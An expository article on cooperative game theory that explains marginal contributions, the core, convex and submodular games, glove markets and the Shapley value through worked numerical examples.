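# Paying participants their marginal contribution in cooperative games: when the payments add up and hold

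## Coalitions, marginal contributions and stable divisions

Cooperative game theory studies groups that can earn more together than their members earn apart, and how such groups can divide the proceeds. One rule pays each participant their marginal contribution, which is the amount by which the total would fall if that participant left. The rule has an obvious appeal, but the payments may not add up to the money the group has, and even if they do, some members might earn more by leaving together. In some games neither problem arises, and identifying those games requires a few definitions.

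### Worth, and what one participant adds

A *coalitional game* consists of a set N of participants and a number v(S) for every group S of them. Each group is a *coalition*, and the group of all participants is the *grand coalition*. The number v(S) is the *worth* of S, the most money its members can make if they deal only with one another. The empty coalition has worth zero.

Take three firms. Alone, each makes nothing. Firms 1 and 2 can make 4 together, firms 1 and 3 can make 3, firms 2 and 3 can make 2, and all three can make 12 (in millions of dollars, say). Writing v(12) for the worth of the coalition of firms 1 and 2, and so on, the whole game is

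v(1) = v(2) = v(3) = 0, v(12) = 4, v(13) = 3, v(23) = 2, v(123) = 12.

Describing what a coalition can achieve with a single number assumes that members can transfer money freely and that a dollar is worth as much to the member who receives it as to the one who gives it up. Kalai (2007), in *Games in Coalitional Form*, explains that this is accurate when each participant's satisfaction is the sum of money and a separate term for everything else, and everyone has enough cash to make the transfers. Firms bargaining over profits come close to meeting these conditions, but a family dividing up chores does not. Shubik (2017), in *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955*, recalls that most economists of the 1950s thought the assumption damaging enough to make the theory nearly useless to them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, had adopted it because it made the calculations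 manageable, and theorists later developed versions of the theory without it. It is the natural starting point for a rule about payments in money.

The joint worth of firms 1 and 2, v(12), must also not depend on what firm 3 does after they leave. If firm 3 would respond with a price war, v(12) is no longer a single number. Serrano's *Cooperative Games* (2007) and Manea's *Cooperative Games* (2017) both set such effects aside, as does most of the theory.

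A game is *superadditive* if two coalitions with no member in common never lose by joining:

v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

The usual reason to expect this is that a merged group can always carry on as two separate groups. Shapley and Shubik (1963), in *Concepts and Theories of Pure Competition*, call the inequality the fundamental economic property of the worth function. It can still fail, for instance where a merger brings coordination costs. Where it holds, applying it repeatedly shows that no way of splitting up the participants creates more than the grand coalition does. The only open question, as Kalai puts it, is then how to allocate what the grand coalition makes.

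The *marginal contribution* of participant i, written M_i, is the worth of everyone minus the worth of everyone except i:

M_i = v(N) − v(N without i).

For the three firms this gives

M_1 = 12 − 2 = 10, M_2 = 12 − 3 = 9, M_3 = 12 − 4 = 8.

The subtracted term is the most the others can make by reorganizing without i, which is often more than they would make by carrying on as before with i's work left undone. A superb manager therefore has a small marginal contribution if a deputy could do the job nearly as well. In business strategy, marginal contribution is called "added value". Brandenburger and Stuart show in *Value-Based Business Strategy* that, under certain conditions, a firm can't capture more than its added value.

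Textbooks such as Endriss's *Fairness in Coalitional Games* (2025) also use "marginal contribution" more broadly, for the amount i adds on joining any coalition C, v(C with i) − v(C). M_i is the special case where C is everybody else, so i joins last. Here, "marginal contribution" without a qualifier means M_i.

M_i is the amount by which the total would fall without i, and should not be read as the part of the total that i produced. In *The Shapley Value*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give the example of a group that makes 1 when complete and 0 when anyone is missing. Everyone's marginal contribution is then 1, so the same unit is counted once for each person who could have prevented it.

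### Three demands on a payment scheme

Suppose the participants have to decide what to do and whom to pay. One might want three things from the result, and they are easy to confuse.

One condition is that the activity creates as much value as possible, regardless of who gets the money. Two workshops might earn 5 each on separate premises but only 8 in total in one building. Moving in together would then waste 2, however they divide the 8.

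Another is *budget balance*, which requires the payments to sum to exactly v(N). The two cramped workshops can satisfy this by taking 4 each, which pays out everything they made, but they are still 2 worse off than they could have been. Conversely, the three firms could choose the best activity available, which makes 12, but break budget balance by promising 5 to each firm, a total of 15.

The literature uses "efficient" for both. One of Lloyd Shapley's axioms for the Shapley value (a rule that averages a participant's contributions over many coalitions) requires payments to add up to v(N). This axiom is now called "efficiency". Serrano says it should have a different name, because adding up implies efficiency in the economist's sense only when the game is superadditive. Otherwise another arrangement of the participants may produce more, as with the workshops. Below, *efficient* describes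 only the activity, and means that no other activity or grouping creates more value. Payments that add up to the total are *budget-balanced*.

The remaining requirement is that no coalition can do better alone. This is trivial to meet on its own because, as Airiau points out in the lecture *The Core*, one can make every payment large enough. The difficulty is satisfying every coalition while staying within the budget.

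If the payments add up to v(N) and give every group at least its own worth, the grand coalition is an efficient way to group the participants, because splitting it into separate groups cannot create more total worth. Each of those groups is already paid at least its worth, and the payments to all of them add up to v(N), so their worths cannot add up to more than v(N). The cramped workshops cannot meet both conditions, since each must receive at least 5 and there are only 8 to share.

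### The core

A *division* is a list of payments, x_i to each participant i, that sums to v(N). The *core* is the set of divisions that give every coalition at least its own worth:

the sum of x_i over the members of S ≥ v(S), for every coalition S.

A division in the core is *stable*. If a coalition S receives less than its worth v(S), its members can leave, make v(S) by themselves, and share it so that each is better off. Such a coalition *blocks* the division.

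The idea is older than game theory. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) described a "contract-curve" of bargains that the parties would not all agree to change, and called a bargain a "final settlement" only if no recontracting within the field of competition could alter it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced the coalitional form of a game in 1944. At Princeton in the early 1950s, Donald Gillies studied the divisions that no coalition can upset, and Shapley, as Shubik remembers it, named them the core. Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, argues that Shapley was also the first to define the core as a solution.

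For the three firms, a division is in the core if it meets all of the following conditions:

- x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 12
- x_1 ≥ 0, x_2 ≥ 0, x_3 ≥ 0
- x_1 + x_2 ≥ 4
- x_1 + x_3 ≥ 3
- x_2 + x_3 ≥ 2

The division (5, 4, 3) is stable. It sums to 12, nobody gets less than zero, and the pairs receive 9, 8 and 7 against worths of 4, 3 and 2, so each pair gets 5 more than its worth.

Now try (11, 1, 0). The total is right and no single firm could do better alone. Firms 1 and 2 have no complaint as a pair, and neither have firms 1 and 3. But firms 2 and 3 receive 1 between them and could make 2 by themselves, say 1.4 for firm 2 and 0.6 for firm 3. Both would gain by leaving, so the division is unstable. Firm 1 can prevent this by handing over a single unit, and (10, 2, 0) is in the core. (That firm 1 then gets exactly M_1 is no accident, since no core division pays anyone more than their marginal contribution.)

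Few people would call (10, 2, 0) a fair division, since firm 3 gets nothing although 8 of the 12 would be lost without it. The core excludes only divisions that some group has both the motive and the means to overturn, and is not meant to capture fairness. Airiau gives the example of two participants who can each earn 5 alone and 20 together. Their positions are identical, but giving 15 to one and 5 to the other is just as stable as giving 10 to each.

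Sometimes the core is empty, because no division gives every group at least what it could get on its own. Suppose any two of three people can seize a prize of 3, while one person alone gets nothing, so that v(12) = v(13) = v(23) = v(123) = 3. Each pair must then receive at least 3. Adding up these three conditions counts every person twice, so twice the total must be at least 9. But the total is 3, so twice the total is only 6.

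Shapley and Shubik use this game to illustrate instability. If the players start from (1.5, 1.5, 0), the first and third can break away and take (1.9, 0, 1.1), which both prefer. The second can then propose (0, 1.5, 1.5) to the third, and both of them prefer that. The first player is now left out and has every reason to start bidding again. The process does not have to stop at any division. The three may still reach an agreement when the core is empty, but whatever they agree on, two of them could do better by dropping the third.

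### Rising and falling contributions

How much a participant adds to a coalition usually depends on who is already in it. In a *convex* game, a participant adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one contained in it. RAND's summary of Shapley's paper *Cores of Convex Games* describes a game where "the incentives for joining a coalition increase as the coalition grows."

The formal condition usually appears in a less friendly shape, also known as supermodularity: for any coalitions S and T,

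v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

To get from here to rising contributions, let S be part of T and let i belong to neither. Apply the inequality to the coalitions "S with i" and T. Their union is "T with i" and their overlap is S, so

v(T with i) + v(S) ≥ v(S with i) + v(T),

and moving two terms across gives v(T with i) − v(T) ≥ v(S with i) − v(S). Oyama (2023), in *Cores of Convex Games*, proves the converse by adding members one at a time, so the two conditions are equivalent. When S and T do not overlap, the inequality is just superadditivity, which every convex game therefore has. The name is not a happy one. Moldovanu and Winter concede that "games of increasing returns" would have been more informative, and keep "convex" only because everyone else does.

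The three firms form a convex game because each firm contributes more as the coalition it joins grows. Firm 1 adds nothing on its own, 4 when it joins firm 2, 3 when it joins firm 3, and 10 when it joins both.

Convexity is a stronger property than having a stable division. Shapley and Shubik work through four games in which three people make 3 together and nothing alone, changing only what a pair can make. Their results, set beside the amounts that successive members add, are these:

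| Worth of each pair | Added by the first, second and third member | Convex? | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 3 | yes | every division without negative payments |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | yes | a hexagon centred on (1, 1, 1) |
| 2 | 0, 2, 1 | no | (1, 1, 1) alone |
| 3 | 0, 3, 0 | no | empty |

The core shrinks as pairs become more valuable, and it becomes empty once a pair is worth more per member than the grand coalition. When each pair is worth 2, the game is no longer convex but still has one stable division.

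A *submodular* game reverses the inequality, so a participant adds at most as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one contained in it.

Costs often behave this way. Kalai describes three municipalities, E, W and S, that need water purification. Separate plants would cost 20, 30 and 50 respectively. A joint plant costs 40 for E and W, 60 for E and S, 80 for W and S, and 80 for all three. E adds 20 to the cost when it builds alone, 10 when it joins either neighbour, and nothing when it joins both. Contributions to cost fall as the coalition grows, so the cost function is submodular. E adds nothing to the savings when it builds alone, 10 when it joins either neighbour, and 20 when it joins both. Contributions to savings rise as the coalition grows, so the game of dividing the savings is convex. Subtracting a submodular cost from the sum of the separate costs always gives a convex game.

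Submodularity across all coalitions is rather odd when v measures money earned instead of costs. For coalitions that do not overlap, it means v(S) + v(T) ≥ v(S ∪ T), the reverse of superadditivity. If a game has both properties, such coalitions gain nothing by joining forces. Diminishing contributions are therefore more interesting when they hold among only some of the participants. Manea gives the example of a firm whose profit depends on how many workers it hires, and whose workers can produce nothing without it. Suppose one worker brings the firm 6 and two bring it 10. Then a worker adds 0 to the other worker alone, 6 to the firm alone, and 4 to the firm and the other worker together. The game as a whole is neither convex nor submodular, but among coalitions that include the firm, each further worker adds less than the one before.

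## Paying everyone their full marginal contribution

If the three firms each collect their full marginal contribution, firm 1 gets 10, firm 2 gets 9 and firm 3 gets 8, a total of 27, but they have only 12 to share. In other games, the same rule leaves money over or uses up the total exactly. We can also learn a lot about stability by comparing the sum of the M_i with v(N), because no stable division pays any player i more than M_i.

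### A ceiling on stable pay

Take any division x in the core. The payments sum to v(N), so everyone other than i receives v(N) − x_i between them. Those others could make v(N without i) by themselves, so stability requires

v(N) − x_i ≥ v(N without i).

Rearranging gives x_i ≤ v(N) − v(N without i) = M_i. If a participant gets more than their marginal contribution M_i, the others would do better as a group without that participant.

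Edelman, Van der Linden and Weymark (2019), in *The Core of a Transferable Utility Game as the Solution*, describe the core as a set of hiring prices that sum to v(N). Each participant in turn chooses a coalition, pays the other members their prices and keeps the rest of its worth. As long as extra members never reduce a coalition's worth, non-negative prices are in the core exactly when everyone would choose to hire everybody. At the prices (5, 4, 3), firm 1 keeps 12 − 4 − 3 = 5 if it hires both of the others, and nothing if it hires only one. At (1, 9.5, 1.5), firm 2's price is above its ceiling, M_2 = 9, so firm 1 keeps 1 by hiring both but 1.5 by hiring only firm 3.

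Core payments also have a lower limit. Quant, Borm and colleagues (2003), in *Compromise Stable TU-Games*, call M_i the "utopia demand" of participant i. Suppose i forms a coalition and pays every other member j their M_j, the most j could get in the core. The largest remainder i can get from any coalition is i's "minimum right", and every core division pays i at least this much and at most M_i. For the three firms, every coalition with more than one member leaves a negative remainder, so each firm does best alone, making 0. Firm 1's stable pay therefore lies between 0 and 10.

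### When the sum is too small, too large or exact

In any core division, each x_i is at most M_i, so v(N), which equals the sum of the x_i, is at most the sum of the M_i. If the M_i add up to less than v(N), the core is empty.

The core is therefore empty if the M_i sum to less than v(N). The rule leaves some of the money undistributed, and handing out the rest would give somebody more than their ceiling. This happens in the earlier game where any two of three people can seize a prize. The other two win the prize no matter who drops out, so all three marginal contributions are 0, and any way of sharing the prize gives someone more than 0.

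If the M_i sum to more than v(N), the rule runs a deficit. Stable divisions may still exist, such as (5, 4, 3) for the three firms, but each gives at least one participant less than M_i.

If the M_i sum to exactly v(N), the only division that can be stable pays everyone M_i. If anyone received less, someone else would have to receive more than their own M_i, which is the most a stable division can give them. Brandenburger and Stuart (2004) use this argument in *Biform Games* to prove that the core is a single point whenever the M_i add up to v(N) and the core is not empty.

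Exact adding up is a delicate property in a small group. Hold the worths of the smaller coalitions fixed and let the grand coalition make one dollar more. Every M_i then rises by a dollar, so with n participants the bill rises by n dollars while the money to pay it rises by one. Only one value of v(N) balances the two. In a game from Leng, Luo and Liang (2020), in *Multi-Player Allocations in the Presence of Diminishing Marginal Contributions*, three participants make 0, 1 and 2 alone, and the pairs make v(12) = 4, v(13) = 5 and v(23) = 7. Varying v(N) gives:

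| v(N) | Marginal contributions | Their sum | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 6.5 | empty |
| 8 | 1, 3, 4 | 8 | (1, 3, 4) alone |
| 9 | 2, 4, 5 | 11 | a triangle with corners (0, 4, 5), (2, 2, 5) and (2, 4, 3) |

In this game, the sum of the M_i determines whether a stable division exists. Leng and colleagues prove that this holds whenever contributions diminish from the second member onwards and nobody ever adds less than they could make alone. They apply the result to airlines that share flight codes and to customers who buy as a group. In general, though, a large enough sum does not guarantee a stable division.

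### Why adding up is not enough

Suppose four participants make 4 together and any three of them make 3. Participants 1 and 2 can make 2.5 as a pair, and every other coalition makes nothing. Each participant's marginal contribution is 4 − 3 = 1, so the payments (1, 1, 1, 1) add up to 4. But participants 1 and 2 receive only 2 between them and could make 2.5, so they leave. The core is empty, because any other division of 4 pays somebody more than 1 and leaves the other three with less than the 3 they could make without that person.

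The problem is that M_i depends only on v(N) and the worth of the coalition without i, not on the worth of any pair. When the payments add up, each coalition that lacks one person receives its worth, because v(N) − M_i = v(N without i). But here participants 3 and 4 together receive 2, although losing both would reduce the group's worth by only 1.5. More generally, when the M_i add up, a coalition S has no reason to leave if and only if losing everyone outside S would reduce the group's worth, by v(N) − v(S), at least as much as the sum of their marginal contributions.

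With three participants, if the game is superadditive and the payments add up to the worth of the full group, no coalition can do better on its own. Each pair leaves out exactly one person, so it receives exactly its worth. A single participant needs M_i ≥ v(i), which is superadditivity applied to i and the other two. Quant and colleagues note the stronger result that the floor and ceiling on each payment completely determine the core of a three-participant game. With four participants, some coalitions leave out two people, and the two limits may no longer be enough to determine the core.

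A complete test of whether the core is non-empty has to involve all the coalitions. Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found one in the 1960s, and Edelman and colleagues restate it. The test can be pictured as a timetable in which every participant divides one unit of time among coalitions, and a coalition that works for a fraction of the time produces that fraction of its worth. The core is non-empty exactly when no timetable produces more than v(N) in total.

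The adding-up test checks only one timetable, in which each coalition of n − 1 members works for 1/(n − 1) of the time. This timetable makes the sum of the v(N without i), divided by n − 1, which exceeds v(N) exactly when the M_i sum to less than v(N). With four participants, each trio works a third of the time and makes 1, for a total of 4. This equals v(N), so the game passes the test. But if the coalitions {1, 2}, {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4} each work half the time, every participant is fully occupied and the coalitions make 1.25 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.25, which is more than v(N).

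The core can also be empty when there is a deficit. If v(N) rises from 4 to 4.1 and nothing else changes, the marginal contributions become 1.1 each and sum to 4.4, which is more than the group has. But the second timetable still yields 4.25, which is more than 4.1, so the core is still empty.

### Rising contributions produce a deficit

In a convex game the rule overspends unless cooperation adds nothing. If the participants arrive one at a time, the amounts they add to those already there sum to v(N), because each amount is measured from the worth already reached. Contributions never fall as the coalition grows, and the largest coalition that i can join is everybody else, so i adds at most M_i on arrival. Therefore v(N) is at most the sum of the M_i.

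If the three firms arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, they add 0, 4 and 8, for a total of 12. The rule would pay them their marginal contributions of 10, 9 and 8, which sum to 27, or 15 more than the total. Only firm 3, the last to arrive, adds as much as the rule would pay it.

The two sums are equal only if every participant i adds exactly M_i on arrival. This must hold in every order, including one in which i comes first, so v(i) = M_i. In a convex game, what i adds to any coalition lies between v(i) and M_i, so it is the same for every coalition. The game is then *additive*, meaning that the worth of each coalition is the sum of what its members could make alone. The rule balances the budget in such a game by paying each participant v(i).

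Quant and colleagues connect these deficits with insolvency by proving that every convex game with three participants is a bankruptcy problem, up to a change of units and a fixed sum added to each person's pay. The three-firm game needs no such adjustment. It corresponds to an estate of 12 with creditors who claim 10, 9 and 8. A group of creditors can count on whatever remains after the other creditors have collected their claims in full. That leaves 12 − 8 = 4 for the first two, 12 − 9 = 3 for the first and third, and 12 − 10 = 2 for the last two, while a single creditor can count on nothing. These amounts are the worths in the three-firm game, and the claims are the firms' marginal contributions.

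Telser (2018), in *Some Strictly Convex Characteristic Functions with a Non Empty Core*, contrasts such cases with the standard economic account, in which a worker's wage equals the value of the worker's marginal product. When the participants' marginal contributions sum to more than the total return, not everyone can be paid their full contribution.

### Falling contributions leave no stable division

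If the game is instead submodular over all participants, the same argument works in reverse. A participant i who joins while others are still missing adds at least M_i, so the M_i sum to at most v(N), with equality only if the game is additive. Otherwise the sum is less than v(N) and the core is empty.

Suppose one person working alone makes 3, a group of two makes 5, and a group of three makes 6. Each person's marginal contribution to the group of three is 6 − 5 = 1, so the rule pays out 3 of the 6. No division of the 6 is stable, because the three people would make 9 in total by working alone, 3 more than they make together.

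*Coreness of Cooperative Games with Truncated Submodular Profit Functions* (Chen, Shan and colleagues, 2018) considers influential people on a social network who sell their combined reach to advertisers. Because their audiences overlap, each new member reaches fewer additional people. But a group earns nothing if its reach is below some threshold, which gives people a reason to join together. Chen and colleagues prove that the core is non-empty in only two cases: when the audiences' sizes add up, or when at least one member is indispensable for reaching the threshold.

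When the worths are 3, 5 and 6, the choice of threshold matters a lot. With a threshold of 5, one person alone earns nothing, while a pair still earns 5 and the trio 6. Joining forces is now efficient, but each M_i is still 1 and the core is still empty. Paying everyone M_i would distribute only 3, half of what the trio earns. With a threshold of 6, only the full trio earns anything, so everyone is indispensable and every division without negative payments is stable. Each M_i is now 6, so paying everyone M_i would require 18, three times what the group has.

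Schulz and Uhan (2013), in *Approximating the Least Core Value and Least Core of Cooperative Games*, point out that the same reasoning applies to costs that rise with congestion. In their example, a group of agents could run all their jobs on one polluting machine but find it cheaper to open a machine each. An authority that wants less pollution could charge for leaving, and they ask how small a charge would keep the group together. For the worths 3, 5 and 6 (with no threshold), the smallest such charge is 1. If everyone gets 2, one person could make 1 more by leaving, and a pair could make 1 more between them. With a smaller charge, each person could get more than 2 by leaving alone, so the three would need more than 6 in total to stay.

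### One glove too many

A market with one surplus item is the simplest case where the rule succeeds. Participants 1 and 2 each own a left-hand glove, and participant 3 owns a right-hand glove. A pair sells for 1, and a single glove is worthless. So v(13) = v(23) = v(123) = 1, and every other coalition makes nothing.

Without one of the left gloves the group still makes 1, and without the right glove it makes 0. The marginal contributions are therefore (0, 0, 1), which add up to the total. This division is also stable, since participant 3 belongs to every coalition that can make anything and already has the whole 1. By the adding-up argument it is the only stable division. (The Shapley value, which averages over orders of arrival, gives each left-glove owner a sixth and lies outside the core, as Alparslan-Gök works out in *Lecture Notes on Cooperative Game Theory*.)

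Under a different division, participants 1 and 3 might sell a pair and take 0.5 each. Participant 2, who earns nothing, can then offer to sell a pair with participant 3 and take only 0.4. Participant 1 can respond by offering to take 0.3. As long as either left-glove owner earns anything, the other can undercut them.

Apartsin and Holzman (2003), in *The core and the bargaining set in glove-market games*, show that this agrees with ordinary market pricing. Any price system that clears the market puts a price of zero on an oversupplied good. If each trader owns one unit of one good, the core consists of exactly the divisions that such prices produce, however many traders there are. The marginal contributions change as right gloves enter the market:

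| Left gloves | Right gloves | M_i of a left-glove owner | M_i of a right-glove owner | Sum of the M_i | v(N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

When one side has more members, each of them has a marginal contribution of zero and the payments add up. When the sides are equal, everyone is needed to complete a pair, so the rule pays for each pair twice. Any price for a left glove between 0 and 1 is then stable.

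Participants 1 and 2 get nothing because each makes the other unnecessary. In any game, if the group can replace someone at no loss, then v(N without i) = v(N), M_i is zero, and no stable division pays that person a positive amount. Interchangeable participants can still be paid if each adds something. The two workers in Manea's example are identical, but each has a marginal contribution of 4, and stable divisions can pay each of them up to 4. Every stable division would pay them zero only if the second worker added nothing.

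### Should a duplicate get nothing?

Zero pay can look harsh, particularly when the gloves represent people's labour. The best argument for paying M_i, even when it is zero, is that it encourages people to make choices before the bargaining starts that raise the total. If i's choices cannot affect v(N without i), any choice that raises the total by a dollar also raises i's pay by a dollar.

Brandenburger and Stuart give an example with two buyers and three firms that each have one unit to sell. Each sale creates a value of 7, so the total is 14. One firm is always superfluous, so all three earn zero. Firm 2 can spend 1 to improve its product and lower its cost, which raises the value of its sale from 7 to 9. The total becomes 16, and firm 2's marginal contribution becomes 2. After the expense, both firm 2 and the group as a whole are ahead by 1. If firm 2 had already been paid for offering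 the same thing as the other firms, it would have had less reason to make the improvement.

But the argument fails if i can change v(N without i). In another of their examples, the three firms' products are each worth 2 to a buyer and cost nothing to make, so two sales create 4 and the firms again earn zero. Now suppose firm 1 can run negative advertising that reduces the value of its rivals' products to 1. The total falls from 4 to 3, but the value the others could create without firm 1 falls from 4 to 2, so firm 1's marginal contribution rises from 0 to 1. The stable division therefore rewards firm 1 for damaging its competitors.

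The game theorist Michael Maschler objected to zero pay on different grounds, using a market that Andrew Postlewaite and Robert Rosenthal had devised. Two traders own two left gloves each, and three traders own one right glove each. The only stable division gives 1 to each right-glove owner and nothing to the others. But if one left-glove trader leaves, only two pairs remain. That trader's marginal contribution is 1, so saying that the group doesn't need them hardly explains the zero pay. As Apartsin and Holzman put Maschler's point, there is an oversupply of left gloves but no oversupply of traders holding them. If a left-glove trader threw one glove away, supply would match demand and the total would still be 3, but some stable divisions would give the left-glove traders positive pay.

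Maschler preferred the *bargaining set*, which consists of the divisions where every objection by one participant against another has a valid counter-objection. In this market it ranges from the core division to one that gives each left-glove trader 1.5 and the right-glove traders nothing. The objection to the core has less force against the rule of paying M_i, which would award all five traders 1 each, a total of 5, and fail for lack of money. It also has less force where each trader on the long side really is superfluous. Apartsin and Holzman constructed such a market and concede that zero pay seems less implausible there.

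Rosenmüller and Sudhölter (2002), in *Formation of Cartels in Glove Markets and the Modiclus*, object more broadly that the core conditions depend only on what a group can achieve alone, whereas a union on strike gets its power from what it can stop others from achieving. They measure a group's "preventive power" by how much the total would fall if the whole group withdrew. For a single participant, this is M_i. The two left-glove owners each have zero preventive power individually but a preventive power of 1 as a pair, because nobody sells anything if both withdraw. They propose a division rule that accounts for both kinds of power and often gives each side of the market an equal share.

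This objection is serious only if the left-glove owners can bind themselves to act together. Suppose they agree to hold out for 0.5 and take 0.25 each. Participant 3 can offer one of them 0.4 and keep 0.6, which leaves both better off than under the agreement. Each member of an informal pact therefore has a reason to break it first, so Rosenmüller and Sudhölter assume that cartel contracts are legal and enforceable, as they are for many unions. Zero is a reasonable forecast for traders who can undercut one another, but not for workers who have already signed up to strike together.

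## Paying by order of arrival, and the Shapley value

Paying everyone M_i treats each participant as the last to join, but only one of them can be last. If participants instead join one at a time and each receives what they add to the group already there, the payments add up to v(N) in every game, even one with an empty core. However, each participant's pay then depends on when they join.

### Lining up the three firms

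If the order is 1, 2, …, n, participant 1 receives v(1), participant 2 receives v(12) − v(1), participant 3 receives v(123) − v(12), and the last participant receives v(N) minus the worth of everybody else together. Each intermediate worth appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum *telescopes* to v(N). The amount each participant receives is their *ordered marginal contribution*, and the list of these amounts is an *ordered payment*.

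The three firms, which make 4, 3 and 2 in pairs and 12 together, can line up in six ways:

| Order of arrival | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 |

Every row sums to 12. The last firm to arrive receives its full marginal contribution of 10, 9 or 8, and the first gets nothing, because no firm makes anything alone. Firm 1's pay ranges from 0 to 10, which is its whole stable range.

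All six orders produce stable divisions. With the order 2, 1, 3, for example, firms 1 and 2 together receive 4, exactly what they could make as a pair. Firms 1 and 3 receive 12 but could make only 3 as a pair, and firms 2 and 3 receive 8 but could make only 2.

### In a convex game every order is stable

Lloyd Shapley proved that this happens in every convex game. He set out his results on these games in a RAND memorandum, *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (1965), and published them as a journal article in 1971.

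Oyama's short proof compares two orders of arrival. In any order, each member of a coalition S joins the members of S who came earlier and perhaps some outsiders. Without the outsiders, each member joins a group no larger than before, so by convexity they add no more than before. Their contributions in this shorter order telescope to v(S). In the original order, the members of S therefore received at least v(S) in total, so they have no reason to leave.

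Ichiishi (1981), in *Super-modularity*, established the converse: if every ordered payment is stable, the game is convex. To see why, take any two coalitions S and T. Line up the people who belong to both, then the rest of T, then the rest of S, then everybody else. The first people in any line always receive exactly what they could make by themselves, so the overlap gets v(S ∩ T), T gets v(T), and the two coalitions combined get v(S ∪ T). Coalition S then receives the combined amount, less what T gets, plus what the overlap gets:

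v(S ∪ T) − v(T) + v(S ∩ T).

If the payment is stable, this is at least v(S), which is the supermodular inequality from the definition of a convex game. So if that inequality fails even once, some order of arrival gives payments that some coalition would reject.

Oyama shows that the ordered payments in a convex game are the corners of the core, so every stable division is a weighted average of them. In the three-firm game, the core is a hexagon whose corners are the six rows of the table. Each participant receives their ceiling, M_i, in a stable division where they arrive last. Different participants reach their ceilings in different divisions, so paying everyone M_i at once creates a deficit.

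### Stable divisions as averages

Outside convex games, some ordered payments are unstable. Any stable divisions that exist are still weighted averages of ordered payments, a result Quant and colleagues credit to Weber's *Probabilistic values for games* (1988). The set of all such averages is now called the *Weber set*.

Proofs that every stable division lies in the Weber set normally use induction on the number of participants, but *A short proof of the inclusion of the core in the Weber set* (Derks, 1992) uses only a standard result from convex analysis. An argument of this kind starts by supposing that some stable division x lies outside the Weber set. One could then attach a weight to each participant's dollars so that x had a lower weighted total than every ordered payment. If the participants line up from the heaviest weight to the lightest, the ordered payment for that line gives the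 first person, the first two, the first three and so on exactly their worth. Because x is stable, it gives each of those groups at least as much. So x puts at least as much money towards the front, where the weights are heaviest, and its weighted total can't be lower than that ordered payment's, which contradicts the choice of weights.

Any stable division can be reached by drawing the order of arrival at random, with suitable odds, and paying each participant their expected marginal contribution. In a convex game, all odds give a stable division, but in other games some odds don't, and sometimes none do.

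### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value*, which Shapley proposed in 1953, gives every order the same odds. Participant i receives their ordered marginal contribution, averaged over all n! orders. Many orders put the same people ahead of i, so it is quicker to sum over coalitions. Writing |S| for the number of members of S, the value pays i

φ_i = the sum, over every coalition S without i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

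The fraction is the chance that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders, and those after i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Firm 1 has a one-third chance of arriving first, a one-third chance of arriving last, and a one-sixth chance each of arriving after only firm 2 or after only firm 3. It therefore receives 0/3 + 4/6 + 3/6 + 10/3 = 4.5.

The three-firm game is convex, so its Shapley value (4.5, 4, 3.5) is an average of six stable divisions and is itself stable. The pairs receive 8.5, 8 and 7.5, well above the 4, 3 and 2 they could make without the third firm. But each firm gets less than half of its full marginal contribution.

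*Encouraging the Grand Coalition in Convex Cooperative Games* (Andreescu and Šunić, 2009) shows that in a convex game, nobody would receive more than their Shapley value if a smaller coalition formed and divided its own worth by the same rule. This property is stronger than stability. If firms 1 and 2 split off and divided their worth of 4 this way, each would get 2, less than either gets now. The proof again removes outsiders from the order of arrival. Each remaining member then arrives after the same players or fewer, and so adds no more than before.

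Stability alone doesn't guarantee this. Andreescu and Šunić consider a rule that averages only the most unequal ordered payments, measured by the sum of squares. For the three firms, that rule averages (10, 0, 2) and (10, 2, 0) to get (10, 1, 1), which is in the core. But if firms 1 and 2 formed a pair and used the same rule, firm 2 would get 2 instead of 1. Firm 1 would never agree to that, so firm 2 can't make it happen. Andreescu and Šunić worry that a participant in this position may stay and work to undermine the larger group.

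### When the average is unstable

In the earlier glove game, participants 1 and 2 each own a left glove, participant 3 owns the only right glove, and a pair sells for 1. In four of the six orders, participant 3 arrives after at least one left glove and collects 1. In the other two, participant 3 arrives first and gets nothing, so the next person completes the pair and collects 1. Averaged over the six orders, participants 1 and 2 get 1/6 each and participant 3 gets 2/3.

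Participants 1 and 3 then receive 5/6 between them, although they could sell a pair for 1. If they leave and take 1/4 and 3/4, both gain. The only stable division here is (0, 0, 1). The Shapley value differs from it because it gives weight to orders in which a left-glove owner faces no competition.

Convexity is sufficient for a stable Shapley value but not necessary. Dehez and Pacini (2024), in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*, list work on finding the right condition, beginning with Iñarra and Usategui (1993), who introduced *average convexity*. This condition considers what a coalition S would lose if each of its members left alone, and what a larger coalition T containing S would lose if each of those same people left alone. The losses to T must add up to at least as much as the losses to S. Convexity requires T's loss to be at least as large as S's for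 each person, not only in total.

To see how much room this leaves, keep the worths of the pairs at 4, 3 and 2 and vary what the three firms make together:

| v(N) | Convex? | Average convex? | Shapley value stable? | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | yes | yes | yes | non-empty |
| from 6.5 to just under 7 | no | yes | yes | non-empty |
| from 5.25 to just under 6.5 | no | no | yes | non-empty |
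| from 4.5 to just under 5.25 | no | no | no | non-empty |
| under 4.5 | no | no | no | empty |

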